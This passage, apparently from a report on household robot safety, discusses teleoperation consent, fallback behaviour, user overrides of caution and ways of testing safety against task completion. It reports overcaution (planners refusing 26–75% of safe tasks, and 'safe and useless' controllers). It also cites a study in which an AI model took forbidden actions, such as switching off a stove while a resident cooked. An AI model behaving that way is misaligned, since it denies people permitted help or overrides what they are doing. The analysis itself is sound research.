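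The consent controls are fairly strict in principle. The owner schedules the session and then has to approve the operator's access, by voice or on the phone. According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, rings at the robot's ears light up blue while someone else is in control, and the owner can end the session at any time. 1X has also promised blurred faces and closed-off rooms.

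1X's remote operator sessions suit planned chores much better than emergencies. Owners can't book a session for the moment a child runs into the kitchen while the robot is handling a pot. An owner who has to approve the operator first is often close enough to deal with the pot, and if the owner is out and misses the message, the operator can't connect to the robot. The operators work in the United States, so unless 1X staffs a night shift, a family in Berlin whose robot gets stuck at 10 a.m. would be calling California at 1 a.m.

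Owners could avoid this by consenting in advance to narrower access. For example, an operator could connect without a booking only when the robot is holding something dangerous, see only the view from a camera near the gripper, and lose access as soon as the robot puts the load down. That would shorten the delay considerably. It would also let someone enter the home's camera system uninvited, which the present design is meant to prevent. Guests and children wouldn't have agreed to it.

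Remote operators may also be unable to help with the soup. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* quotes 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, as ruling out hot, sharp and overly heavy things. If that limit also applies under remote control, the operator can turn the robot away from the pot but can't have it move the pot somewhere safer.

Critics object to letting strangers into the home at all. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* raises the prospect of someone ransacking a home by remote control, since the robot has arms as well as a camera. 1X says in its FAQ that it doesn't sell customers' data or build profiles of them, and that they can opt out of helping to improve the robot. But the operator can still see into the homes of customers who opt out, because steering the robot requires the camera. The Jerusalem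 Post reports that Børnich concedes a security breach is always possible.

Defenders reply that people already let cleaners and electricians into their homes, BGR notes. The comparison is reasonable for the operator but less so for a hacker, because the robot and its cameras stay in the home after a cleaner would have left. An opinion piece in The Robot Report argues that 1X should go further and sell NEO mainly as a way for people to do housework remotely. It also argues that the company should disclose when a person is in control and protect the operators' anonymity. Protecting their anonymity is understandable, but it means that the family doesn't know who is looking inside their home.

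### When many robots ask at once

Remote help is affordable because one operator can serve many homes, as long as the homes need help at different times. Suppose a company has 10,000 robots that each need five minutes of help a day, with requests spread evenly over 14 hours. That keeps about 60 operators busy, and the company employs 70 to be safe. Then a faulty software update stops 2,000 robots at once, adding 10,000 minutes of work. Ordinary requests still occupy about 60 operators, so the other 10 need about 16 hours to clear the backlog.

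A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 darkened traffic lights across much of the city and left some of Waymo's driverless cars waiting for human help. By Waymo's account, its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. They got through more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday, but the requests came in a burst, a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks out of caution when its service was smaller. It later announced that it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

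A power cut could be worse for household robots because it also takes out the home Wi-Fi, so the robots would need help and be unable to ask for it. Hiring more operators would be expensive. It is cheaper to release updates to a few hundred homes at a time, and to fix a shared cause once for all the robots it has stopped. The queue should also depend on each robot's state, so that a robot holding a hot pot gets help before one that can't find the laundry basket. That only helps if few robots are holding hot pots, which is another reason for robots to put down what they are carrying before they call.

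### What the robot does if nobody answers

*Physical AI* notes that a robot needs a safe waiting behaviour if help will take longer than its remaining safety margin. The soup robot's margin might be ten minutes (an invented figure), after which holding the pot would overheat its arm motors. Suppose an adult at home answers within that time in 90% of cases, a relative in 50% and an operator in 80%. If these are independent, the chance that nobody answers in time is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01, or 1 in 100. During a power cut, the relative and the operator may both be out of reach, which raises the chance to 1 in 10, far too high when the robot is holding a pot over a toddler.

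The robot should therefore choose a state that it can stay in even if no answer ever comes. One possible sequence, again with invented times, is:

1. Immediately: put the pot at the back of the counter, turn off the stove if it is on, and ask aloud.
2. After 30 seconds: send a message to the adults in the household.
3. After five minutes: try a relative, then an operator if the owner has agreed to that.
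4. After 20 minutes: give up the errand, tell the adults where the pot is, and move out of the way.

Silence should never count as permission. A robot that asks "Shall I carry on?" and carries on after 30 seconds without an answer has only given a warning. A hot iron is still an exception, because the robot has to turn it off before asking. If it can no longer do so, it should keep raising the alarm until its battery runs out, instead of stopping after 20 minutes.

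Before picking up the pot, the robot should check for a free surface along the way where it can set the pot down while it waits for an answer. If it finds none and no adult is nearby, it should leave the soup on the stove with the stove off. If the pot is already at the back of the counter, the soup may cool below the 50 °C in the earlier trigger rule within an hour or two. The robot could then take it to the table without an answer, though the family would probably want it reheated.

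## How much say the user has over the robot's caution

When the robot does reach an adult, the reply may be an order to ignore the danger and carry on. Whether it should obey depends largely on who could get hurt, as three invented cases show:

- A woman of 80 who lives alone wants her tea very hot. Her robot lets every drink cool to 55 °C before carrying it.
- A father sees the soup robot stop for his small child and tells it to carry on past her.
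- A man declines the tablets that his daughter told the robot to bring him.

The tea puts only the woman at risk, and she knows how hot it is, whereas the soup endangers a child who can't consent to the risk. An adult guest in the same kitchen could hear a warning and step back, but coming to lunch doesn't mean the guest has accepted the risk of being scalded. An adult with advanced dementia may be no more able to consent than the child. Who is at risk can also change within minutes. If the woman's grandson climbs onto her lap, her tea endangers him too.

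If a man refuses to take his tablets, his choice mainly affects his own health, but which response is cautious is less obvious. The robot could accept his refusal, keep asking or tell his daughter. He may have a good reason to refuse, such as side effects, or he may be confused.

### The argument for deference

Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, defend the user's right to decide. They worked on ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted a robot called Care-O-bot as a home companion for older people. They list six values such a robot should serve: autonomy, independence, enablement (access to the means of reaching one's goals), safety, privacy and social connectedness. They argue that autonomy should normally come first when these values conflict.

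Sorell and Draper start from how people treat younger adults. A forgetful or immobile person of 45 is still allowed to take risks that their family dislikes. Growing old doesn't by itself make anyone less able to decide, so older people without cognitive impairment should have the same freedom, including to make mistakes. If a user would rather be bruised for a week than stay seated or use a walking frame, the robot shouldn't interfere, and the user should be able to turn off its reminders about the frame. Sorell and Draper accept that a fall that is minor at 45 may be serious at 90, but they want the threshold for intervening to stay high because a very conservative safety regime could leave an older person with hardly any autonomy.

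A cautious robot can also take away the independence it was bought to support. If the woman can't get hot tea from the robot, she has to make it herself or do without. Suppose the robot would scald her once in 10,000 cups, and she would scald herself once in 1,000 because her hands shake. If the robot's lukewarm tea leads her to make one cup in five herself, her risk is 0.2 × 1/1,000, or one scald in 5,000 cups, which is twice the risk if the robot served all her tea hot.

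### The argument for firm limits

A robot carries out a risky act itself, whereas a relative might only permit it by looking away. The robot also may not understand what it is doing. Sorell and Draper discuss a user who orders a lifting robot to drop them from a high balcony. They think the robot should refuse even if the user's choice is competent and autonomous, because the robot would not normally be able to tell whether it is.

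Bystanders are another reason to limit the user's control, since the owner can't accept a risk on a guest's behalf. The manufacturer also has reason to set limits, because it may have to compensate people who are injured and must choose rules for homes it will never see. If it sells 10,000 robots and 1% of owners change a setting unwisely, 100 homes become more dangerous.

Supporters of deference can reply that doubts about a user's competence justify refusing an order to drop someone from a balcony, but not a request for tea. A human helper would also refuse the balcony order, so that limit doesn't treat older people worse than anyone else. But people can use a kettle without having their judgement tested first. Manufacturers that want to avoid legal claims may also forbid requests that are reasonable for the user.

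Supporters of firm limits can answer that few risks are purely personal. If the woman scalds herself, her daughter may have to take a week off work. Sorell and Draper consider whether people who depend more on carers should have less freedom to take risks. They aren't persuaded, and they put the burden of proof on carers who want a veto. But they have in mind people with moderate physical disability and nearly intact mental abilities, so their argument is weaker for someone who needs constant care.

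Parents carry hot soup past their children every day, and the father could argue that he is entitled to decide what risks his daughter runs. But when he carries the pot himself, he can feel her bump against his leg and lift it out of the way. The robot can't do this, even if he tells it to carry on. His authority also doesn't extend to a neighbour's child who has come to play. If the robot refuses his order, he can pick his daughter up or carry the soup himself, so the family loses little.

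The robot should therefore give the woman her hot tea and refuse to carry the soup past the child. It should normally accept the man's refusal to take his tablets, but it needs a rule for when missing doses becomes dangerous.

### What older people and carers wanted

Draper and Sorell later tested their ranking on the people it concerned. *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (2016) reports on 21 focus groups with 123 participants in France, the Netherlands and the UK. Older people, relatives or friends who looked after someone, and professional carers met separately to discuss invented conflicts over a robot.

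In one story, Louis is 75 and falls about once a week. He can usually get up with the robot's help, but he once lay on the floor for several hours and developed a bladder infection. His daughters-in-law had to take turns staying with him. They now want the robot to alert them whenever he falls, but he objects.

Participants generally put autonomy first, but in every group the predominant feeling was that the robot should call for help after a fall even against Louis's wishes. Participants mostly favoured giving him time to get up first. One professional carer suggested an alert after ten minutes in the same spot. Louis could choose the delay within narrow limits and decide who received the alert, but he couldn't turn it off. Draper and Sorell concluded that safety might matter more than they had supposed.

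Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016), in *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey*, used the same groups to examine refusal. In their story, Marie has leg ulcers and should walk more, but she sends the robot to the kitchen for her drinks. The groups discussed whether it should refuse so that she has to get up. Most of the older participants thought the user should always stay in control. Some professional carers could imagine overruling her, usually for safety. Participants also saw that refusing could harm Marie, because she might go without water and become dehydrated. Bedaf and colleagues reason that the robot would eventually have to fetch the drink.

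Obedience also has a drawback, since a robot that fetches everything may weaken the abilities Marie still has. Older participants wanted the user to be in control, but they also thought that someone who had agreed to have the robot should honour that agreement, even when the robot seemed to nag.

Draper and Sorell build on this idea of an agreement. Before the robot arrives, the user would learn what it can do, choose which functions are useful, and find out how to refuse or withdraw cooperation. Trial periods with and without the robot would show what the choice means in practice. For the man with the tablets, the agreement could state how many missed doses are dangerous enough for the robot to tell someone. Until then, it would only remind him. They also think doctors and nurses should need his consent to use the robot's records to check whether he is telling the truth. Patients without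 a robot can mislead their doctors, and he should have the same freedom.

These findings show which considerations people find important but don't measure how many people hold each view. The researchers wrote the stories to bring out conflicts between values they had already chosen, so the broad agreement with their list is less impressive. The stories also leave out homes where the robot serves several people, so they provide little evidence about the father and his child, and an agreement with him couldn't bind her anyway.

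### How people react to a refusal

More recent experiments suggest that people don't mind a robot refusing when the danger is plain. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) gave 54 people ten written scenarios. In one, a supervisor asks a robot to lift a crate stacked above its rated capacity. Each participant saw one of three responses to each scenario and rated the robot from 1 to 7.

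| Robot's response | Example | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys | Lifts the crate | 2.84 |
| Refuses and expresses concern | Worries that someone could get hurt | 6.11 |
| Refuses and offers an alternative | Offers to fetch a dolly | 6.20 |

Participants trusted both kinds of refusal far more than obedience. Trust differed very little between the two refusals, though participants judged the one that offered an alternative safest. Nobody rated a bare "no", so the study can't show how much stating the concern or offering an alternative added. Most participants were aged 18 to 24 and lived in Ukraine, and they judged stories about workplaces and public spaces rather than a robot that was keeping them from something they wanted.

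Every request in the study was also clearly risky. Needless refusals of safe requests may be the more common problem at home, since the closed planners Cui and colleagues tested restricted between 26% and 75% of safe tasks. Kuzmenko and Shvai cover needless refusals only in a simulation, where software agents learn when to obey, refuse, ask or propose something else. Removing the last two options raised the share of risky commands that ended in harm from 1.7% to 5.0%, which supports giving a robot more choices than obeying or refusing.

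The simulation is less informative about trust, which it calculates with a formula. Trust rises after a safe outcome or an explained refusal, falls after an accident and fades over time. The formula has no penalty for refusing a safe request, so an agent could gain trust by explaining a pointless refusal. That seems unlikely to work in a real household.

Studies of mistakes and alarms offer some indirect evidence. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tracked trust during construction-style tasks and found that success quickly raised it, failure cut it sharply, and people became less willing to give the robot work again after as few as two errors. When the robot reacted to its error with facial expressions and sounds, people felt better about the interaction, but this only partly restored their belief in its reliability. A family may well also see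 it as a failure when the robot puts an object down needlessly, and if so, a friendly apology won't make up for many such failures.

*See Something, Say Something* (2026) tested a mobile robot that warns people about hazards. One version matched the urgency of its warning to the situation, while the other used fixed priorities. The first raised fewer unnecessary alarms, and 78% of participants preferred it. The participants were recruited at a university and watched as bystanders, so the alarms didn't interrupt their own tasks. Residents who hear the alarms every day might have a stronger preference.

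People can also trust a robot too much. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a healthcare robot contradicted what a person remembered. Participants tended to follow the robot, and many still did when they suspected a malfunction. If the man says he has already taken the tablets, but the robot has no record of it and insists he hasn't, he may believe the robot and take a second dose. The robot should treat what he says as evidence that its record could be wrong, and suggest checking the pill box or asking his daughter.

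### How stricter caution can make a home less safe

Users who find a robot irritating can ignore it, work around it or switch it off. In *Does A Loss Of Social Credibility Impact Robot Safety?*, Menon and Holthaus use Care-O-bot to explain why this is a safety problem. Much of such a robot's safety work depends on a person acting. For example, if it reports that the oven is on, somebody still has to turn the oven off.

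A robot's "social credibility" is the degree to which it follows the social norms of its surroundings. It loses credibility when it interrupts a conversation or repeats a reminder too often. If its credibility falls below a certain level, called the disengagement threshold, people may stop responding to it. A user who has learned to ignore its offers of tea may also ignore its warning about the oven.

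The paper reports no experiment of its own, and most of its evidence comes from studies of other machines. In one study it cites, drivers wanted to be able to turn off an irritating speed warning even though they agreed it would help. In another, airline pilots tended to check the panel showing their instructions to the automation rather than the display showing what it was doing. Menon and Holthaus infer that untrained users may try to "debug" a robot that behaves unexpectedly instead of dealing with the hazard. For example, the father might restart the soup robot instead of looking behind the kitchen island for his daughter.

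The focus groups provided similar evidence. Older participants told Bedaf and colleagues that reminders would annoy them if they came too often, in a mechanical voice or during a good film. One informal carer predicted that their father would respond to a robot's prompts with "Switch that device off".

The loss of safety can be larger than the gain from a stricter trigger. The figures below are invented, except for the number of false activations, which comes from the earlier calculation of how often a monitor would be wrong.

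| | Lenient trigger | Strict trigger |
|---|---|---|
| False activations per week | 1 | 35 |
| Hazards caught while switched on | 80% | 95% |
| Share of the time the family leaves it on | 95% | 50% |
| Hazards caught overall | 76% | 47.5% |

The strict trigger is better only if the family leaves it on more than 80% of the time, since 0.76 / 0.95 = 0.8. No household study has measured that share, so designers can't yet calculate the best setting. They could measure it by recording when owners switch protection off, and shouldn't assume it always stays on.

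Switching off the cautious default is also easier to detect than working around it. The father may tell the robot that the pot is cold, cover a sensor or carry the soup himself. In each case the robot would record fewer activations of the default, and the manufacturer might conclude that the kitchen had become safer.

Menon and Holthaus suggest saving interruptions for when they matter. A robot close to the disengagement threshold could postpone greetings and offers of drinks, show a message on its screen instead of speaking, or approach and wait for the person to begin. It would still interrupt loudly for a fire, even though it may lose some credibility by doing so. This works for prompts but doesn't help when a robot keeps stopping in the middle of an errand. In that case, the designers have to reduce false activations or let the user correct them.

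### Ways to share the decision

The table compares five designs. Its entries are judgements based on the three cases.

| Design | Very hot tea | Soup past the child | Declined tablets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | Always arrives lukewarm | Robot refuses | Daughter hears about every missed dose | Ignores competent choices |
| Adjustable caution | She sets the temperature once | Dangerous if one setting covers everybody | He chooses how often it reminds him | Settings can outlast the reason for them |
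| One-time override with confirmation | She confirms every cup | Acceptable only if the robot is mistaken | He skips today's dose | Confirming becomes a habit |
| Separate permissions | Hot for her, cooler for her grandson | No adult can waive the child's protection | He decides, and a visitor can't | Robot must recognise people |
| Stated reason and alternative | Offers a mug with a lid | Offers to wait until the child has moved | Offers to come back at noon | Doesn't settle what happens if the user insists |

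Letting users adjust the robot's caution suits lasting preferences about their own safety, such as how hot they like their tea. A single slider from "careful" to "relaxed" would be a mistake, because a woman who moved it to get hotter tea would also let the robot walk closer to her grandson.

A one-time override is more useful for correcting the robot's facts. If the "child" on the floor is a doll, the father knows something the robot doesn't. Telling it to carry on although he can see a real child is a different matter, because he is then accepting a risk for her. An override for the soup could work like this:

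1. The robot says what it has detected and where.
2. The father tells it what is wrong, for example that it has seen a doll.
3. The robot looks again from another angle.
4. If what it sees fits his explanation, it carries on slowly, with its collision protection still active.
5. The override ends with the errand, or as soon as the robot detects someone new.

If the "doll" gets up and walks, the robot stays where it is, whatever he says.

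Even this override depends on a reasonably accurate trigger. With 35 false activations a week, the father would nearly always be right to confirm, and he would soon do it without looking. If there were only one a week, a much larger share of activations would be real, so he would have a reason to check the floor. Asking him to confirm twice probably wouldn't help, because he would get used to saying yes both times.

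Separate permissions must specify who may give an order and whose safety it may affect. According to Sorell and Draper, Care-O-bot's design in ACCOMPANY let it tell its user from visitors and give the user's orders more authority. But even the owner's authority covers only the owner's own risk. A sensible rule would let anyone, including a child or guest, make the robot more cautious, but let only the adults at risk make it less cautious. If the robot can't tell who is speaking or who is nearby, it should apply the child's limits.

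A robot with any of the other designs can also explain why it stopped and offer an alternative. If it says, "I've stopped because there is a child by the table. Shall I wait, or will you pick her up?", the father can check the reason and has a quick way to get his lunch. Without an explanation, he has to guess why it stopped and may start looking for a fault in the robot.

### Which settings a user may loosen

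A robot can combine these designs, with fixed limits on serious harm and on risks to others, and adjustable settings for everything else. Below is one possible division, in which the range for the fall alert is invented.

| Setting | How far the user may loosen it |
|---|---|
| Temperature of the user's own drinks | Freely, while no child or guest is within reach |
| Reminders and offers of help | Freely, including turning them off |
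| Reports of missed tablets | Up to the danger level in the prior agreement |
| Delay before a fall alert | Between 5 and 30 minutes, but not off |
| Distance kept from adults who have agreed | Down to the manufacturer's minimum |
| Rules for hot loads near children | Not at all |
| Collision stops, force limits and the emergency stop | Not at all |

The fall alert is the hardest of these to justify. Someone who fully understands the danger may still prefer the risk of lying on the floor to having relatives rush round. The focus groups would overrule them, and alerting by default seems right for most people. But if the argument for deference is right, a competent adult who lives alone should at least be able to turn the alert off for an hour for privacy. Draper and Sorell suggest something similar for the robot's monitoring in general, though they warn that an abusive carer could force the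 person to switch it off.

Collision protection is different because it protects anyone in the robot's way. Menon and Holthaus describe how Care-O-bot's three laser scanners detect obstacles all round the base at ankle height and can trigger switches that cut the drive to its joints. Sensors like these can't distinguish the owner's legs from a guest's, so a looser setting would also expose guests to a risk that only the owner has accepted.

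These stops also have to work when everything above them has failed, including the planner, the monitor and the owner's judgement about the other settings. Menon and Holthaus point out that users who define their own behaviours for a robot can accidentally defeat its safety functions, for example by making it wait in a room from which it can't see them. Giving users more freedom at the upper levels therefore makes the household rely more on the stops at the lowest level. The manufacturer's tested stopping distances also depend on that level.

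The user would gain little from a higher speed. Raising the soup robot's speed from 0.8 to 1.4 metres per second saves about three seconds on the way to the table, but the robot then has to detect a running child from more than a metre farther away. Few people would knowingly make that trade, but they might make it without realising if the setting were called "faster service".

Some owners have good reason to want different limits. A robot can't help someone out of a chair if it stops at every touch, and in a narrow kitchen its usual safety margin may block the only route. The manufacturer could offer separate modes for these situations, each with its own tested limits on speed and force. The owner would choose "help me stand up" but couldn't edit the limits behind it, and the robot would return to its normal limits once the person was standing. Such a mode would need a lot of testing. Care-O-bot's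 arms, for example, have no sensors to prevent crushing injuries, so someone has to watch the robot constantly when it uses them near people.

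## Measuring safety against task completion

The manufacturer's safety team, a testing company or a care home that wants to buy robots may have to decide whether to accept a robot's default settings. They need to know how much housework goes undone because of the robot's caution and how much harm that caution prevents, so a test has to measure both. The test of the soup errand uses cold water instead of soup and a child-sized dummy instead of a child. All of the soup robot's results below are invented.

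### What to count

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Harm-free completion rate | Permitted tasks finished without harm, divided by all permitted tasks requested |
| Harmful events per hour | Scalds, bumps, spills and breakages per hour of work, with a separate rate for each level of severity |
| Missed hazards | Staged hazards in which the default didn't fire and the dummy came to harm, divided by all staged hazards |
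| False activations per hour | Number of false activations, divided by hours of work |
| Time added | Duration of the errand minus its duration with the default switched off |
| Human interventions per task | Rescues, remote-control sessions and answered questions, divided by tasks requested |
| Harm caused by the default | Harmful events that the cautious action itself causes, divided by activations |

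Refused and abandoned tasks count as unfinished. Testers should set the list of permitted tasks before the trials begin, because banning tasks later could raise the completion rate. They should also list separately the tasks that a remote operator finished, since those show what the operator can do.

Harm rates per hour can mislead when caution makes the robot slower. If a robot spills soup four times in 1,000 six-metre trips at 0.8 metres per second, that is 1.9 spills per hour of walking. At 0.25 metres per second, the same four spills come to 0.6 per hour, although the number of spills per trip is unchanged. Testers should therefore report harm per task as well.

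False activations are easier to count in a test than in a home because the testers know whether they put the dummy in the robot's way. If the default activates when they didn't, they can turn the default off and repeat the errand from the same start to see whether anything goes wrong. This is safe to try with cold water and no child in the room.

### How a bad robot can score well

Completion rate and collision rate need to be considered together, because a reckless robot can complete more tasks by delivering soup even when a child is in the way, while a robot that stays on its charger avoids collisions but completes nothing.

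Simulated trials by Zhong and colleagues show that a collision rate can be misleading. When the robot chose at random among movements that passed the constraint check, it had a collision in 7% of runs, compared with 9% for the version with the learned ranking alone. But it finished only 31% of its tasks, compared with 59%, and got stuck more than twice as often. Zhong and colleagues call a controller that stops constantly "safe and useless". To detect such controllers, they also report how often the check rejects a movement (14% for their full system) and how often the robot has to use its fallback ladder (8%).

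Tests of AI agents (language models that can use tools or control devices) often measure only safety. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 such benchmarks. They also ran twelve models on four benchmarks and found that the rankings agreed no better than chance, perhaps partly because the four covered different kinds of risk. Still, a planner that comes first in one safety test may do badly in another, so testers shouldn't rely on a single one.

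Figure, an American maker of humanoids, used a stricter score when it tested its control model Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes in 2026. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), the robot had to finish the whole task within a time limit, such as three minutes per towel, and the run counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety reasons. A robot therefore couldn't score well by acting recklessly or by staying still. But nearly hitting someone counts the same as folding a towel badly, so the score doesn't show how dangerous the failures were.

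### Varying the trigger

One trigger threshold gives only one combination of harm and completed work. To see what else the design could achieve, testers can go through these steps:

1. Choose the tasks, the kitchens and the share of runs that will contain a staged hazard.
2. Set the lowest acceptable completion rate and the highest acceptable rate for each kind of harm.
3. Run the robot at several thresholds, each time from the same starting scenes.
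4. Plot harm against harm-free completion, with one point for each setting.
5. Discard every setting that is worse than another one on both.
6. Apply the limits from step 2 to the settings that remain.
7. Test the chosen setting again in new scenes.

Testing every setting on the same starting scenes prevents one from looking better because it had easier kitchens. The last step is necessary because the setting that scores best out of several probably did so partly by luck. Recordings can reduce the work, since a monitor's stored scores show when it would have fired at each threshold. But they can't show whether the robot would then have spilled the soup or finished the errand, so those results need new runs.

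The table gives results for 1,000 soup errands per setting.

| Setting | Errands completed without harm | Spills |
|---|---|---|
| Robot never picks up the pot | 0 | 0 |
| Very strict trigger, pot put down | 640 | 3 |
| Strict trigger, pot put down | 820 | 1 |
| Loose trigger, sudden stop | 880 | 15 |
| Loose trigger, pot put down | 930 | 4 |
| Default switched off | 960 | 19 |

The very strict trigger does worse than the strict one on both spills and completed errands, perhaps because each extra put-down is another chance to spill. The sudden stop does worse than putting the pot down at the same threshold. Discarding these two leaves four settings. They include the robot that never picks up the pot, which has no spills, and the robot with no default, which completes the most errands. Only the limits from step 2 rule out these two robots. If the testers require at least 800 completed errands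 and at most five spills per 1,000, the strict and loose triggers that put the pot down remain.

### Choosing between 820 and 930 errands

The loose trigger results in 110 more completed errands and three more spills than the strict one. The strict trigger therefore results in about 37 fewer completed errands (110 / 3) for each spill it prevents.

Whether the strict trigger is worth the lost errands depends on how much harm the spills would cause. On the scale used earlier, having a parent carry the pot counts as 7 and a severe scald as 10,000, so the 37 errands lost for each spill prevented count as about 257. If wet floors and minor burns count as 0, the strict trigger is worth having when more than about one spill in 39 would severely scald a child.

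The difference in spills could also be chance. If both triggers were equally safe, each of the five spills would be equally likely to happen with either one, like a coin toss. Of the 32 possible sequences of five tosses, 12 split at least as unevenly as four to one, so the p-value is 12 / 32 = 0.375.

The difference in completed errands is far too large to be due to chance, and the true gap is probably between 80 and 140 per 1,000. The testers therefore know fairly well how many errands are lost to the strict trigger, but not how many spills it prevents. Allowing for chance in the spill counts, the strict trigger might lose as few as 15 errands for each spill avoided, or it might not avoid any spills.

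A p-value of 0.4 doesn't show that the two triggers are equally safe. If the same pattern continued over 3,000 errands each, with 3 spills against 12, p would fall to about 0.035. The testers would need roughly 4,000 to 5,000 errands per trigger to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fourfold difference at these rates. They should choose the number in advance, because testing until p is low enough will eventually produce a significant result even if the triggers are equally safe.

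Published trials are often smaller than this. Zhong and colleagues' 600 runs per version give a margin of error of about 3.9 percentage points on a completion rate of 62%. On a collision rate of 3%, the margin is about 1.4 points, nearly half the rate.

If the decision can't wait, the strict trigger seems the better choice for hot soup in homes with small children. The family loses about one errand in nine, but the manufacturer can loosen the trigger once there is better evidence.

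### How many clean trials are enough

A spill that happens a few times in 1,000 errands is common compared with a severe scald. For an event that rare, the testers will probably see no cases at all, and they have to work out how much that proves. If the true probability of harm is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which that chance falls to 5%:

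(1 − r)^n = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3 / n

After 1,000 trials without a scald, the testers can be 95% confident only that the scald rate is below 3 in 1,000. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without a scald. One robot doing 20 trials an hour would take 1,500 hours. A hundred homes, each with two soup errands a day, would take 150 days. If one scald happens, the total rises to about 47,000 trials. If the testers fix the cause, they have to start the count again, because the changed robot is a new, untested design.

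Splitting the accident into stages can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose the robot completes 3,000 errands without spilling, which puts the spill rate below 1 in 1,000. The testers then tip a pot of water on purpose 30 times near a dummy child, and none of the water reaches it, so fewer than about one spill in ten should hit a child. Multiplying the two bounds gives a hit rate below 1 in 10,000 after 3,030 trials, but with only 90% confidence, because either bound could be wrong. This method also fails if spills are most likely when the child is close enough to bump the robot, so some trials need a dummy that pushes against the robot's legs.

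The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but 30,000 errands in one kitchen are not. *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulation study of household robots and connected devices, shows how much results can depend on the home. It tested the AI model Gemma 4 31B on 174 combinations of home and task in ten homes other than its main test house. A scripted program had completed all 174. The model passed 42.0% of them, while its results on the same tasks in the main test house would have suggested 60.3%.

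Gemma also took forbidden actions in 15 of these runs, after taking none in the main house. In seven of the eight homes where the researchers tested it, the model switched off the stove while a resident was cooking. Tests in the main house alone would have missed this false activation. If a hazard depends on the layout of the home, testing more homes matters more than testing more errands, and even after 30 homes without a problem, the problem could still occur in up to 10% of homes.

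### What each kind of test can show

Simulation is the cheapest way to test many thresholds, layouts and unlucky coincidences without risking injury. It helps researchers discard bad settings and find situations worth testing physically. But the simulated child moves only as programmed, and the simulated soup may slosh too little, so spill rates from simulation need to be checked against tests with real pots.

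Staged hazards show whether real sensors detect a person-shaped object and whether the robot stops in time. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes the objects that industrial standards prescribe for these tests, such as cylinders and cones that represent a whole body or a leg. Some have a black covering that reflects only 1.8% of the light, like black corduroy trousers, because laser scanners have trouble detecting dark clothes.

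These industrial tests assume healthy adults who know the risks of their workplace, and they consider harm to only one person at a time. For a kitchen, testers would have to add runs with a crawling dummy, a dummy that comes out from behind the kitchen island, and two dummies at once. If the robot responds correctly to all of 60 staged hazards, its miss rate for hazards of that kind is probably below 5%. Testers should mix these runs with runs without hazards, because otherwise a robot that stops every time would get a perfect score.

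Fault injection means breaking something on purpose, for example by freezing the camera image, cutting the Wi-Fi or jamming the gripper. It shows whether the default still works when part of the robot fails, but not how often such faults occur. Testers should inject each fault in every state of the task, since Liu and colleagues found that a policy that avoided a task from the start could still finish it once the object was in its gripper. Testing six faults in five states, with 20 repeats of each combination, takes 600 runs. Even if all 20 repeats of one combination go well, its failure rate could be as high as 14%.

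Only monitored use in real homes shows how often children run in, how often the robot takes its default action and how families react. It is a poor way to measure severe harm, because the supervisor steps in before anyone gets hurt. Testers should therefore record each intervention as a possible missed hazard and recreate the situation later with a dummy.

Memmesheimer and colleagues gradually moved three robots from controlled conditions to public use between 2023 and 2025. One cleaned parks, another cleaned pedestrian underpasses and the third helped visitors in a library. The jobs differed so much that the team could make only limited comparisons between the results. They recommend a common procedure for choosing measures, with safety always among them, rather than one fixed list for every robot. For a household robot, this would mean keeping the measures in the table but choosing separate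 hazards and limits for soup, knives and medicine.

### What robots in real homes have shown so far

No known data from 1X, Figure or any other maker of home humanoids show how often their robots stop, activate falsely or need human help in customers' homes, though a few related numbers are available.

The most useful data come from Figure's test of Helix 2.5 in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robot tidied toys, folded towels and made beds, and finished 237 of 420 attempts (56%), according to Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that these results are the company's own and have not been independently peer reviewed. There seems to be no public breakdown of the 183 failures, so nobody outside Figure can tell how many were safety interventions. Even if none were, 420 attempts would only show that such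 interventions happen in fewer than about one attempt in 140. The tasks also involved no hot liquids, blades or medicine.

An earlier demonstration by Figure is even less informative. Its robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions over four minutes without human help. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* noted that there was no information on error rates or how many attempts the footage took.

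The closest thing to an intervention rate for NEO is MIT Technology Review's assessment, cited in *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), that the robot still needs a remote operator for most tasks. The same survey notes that makers of consumer humanoids haven't disclosed how many robots they have shipped. Without that number, even a complete list of accidents wouldn't give an accident rate.

Factory trials provide more hours of data, but they don't establish how safe a robot would be in a home. An earlier Figure robot worked for about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina in 2025, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. If nobody was hurt in that time, the injury rate could still be as high as one in about 420 hours. A home robot that works two hours a day would reach 420 hours in seven months. BMW had also added safety barriers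 that a home wouldn't have.

Makers could collect much better data with little extra effort, since the robot already has to detect its own stops. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026), a review of robots for older people, recommends recording how often a robot docks successfully, how often it reacts to speech that wasn't meant for it, and how often it raises an alert. A care home could agree to buy robots only if they record these figures and their hours of use.

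### Signs of a badly set default

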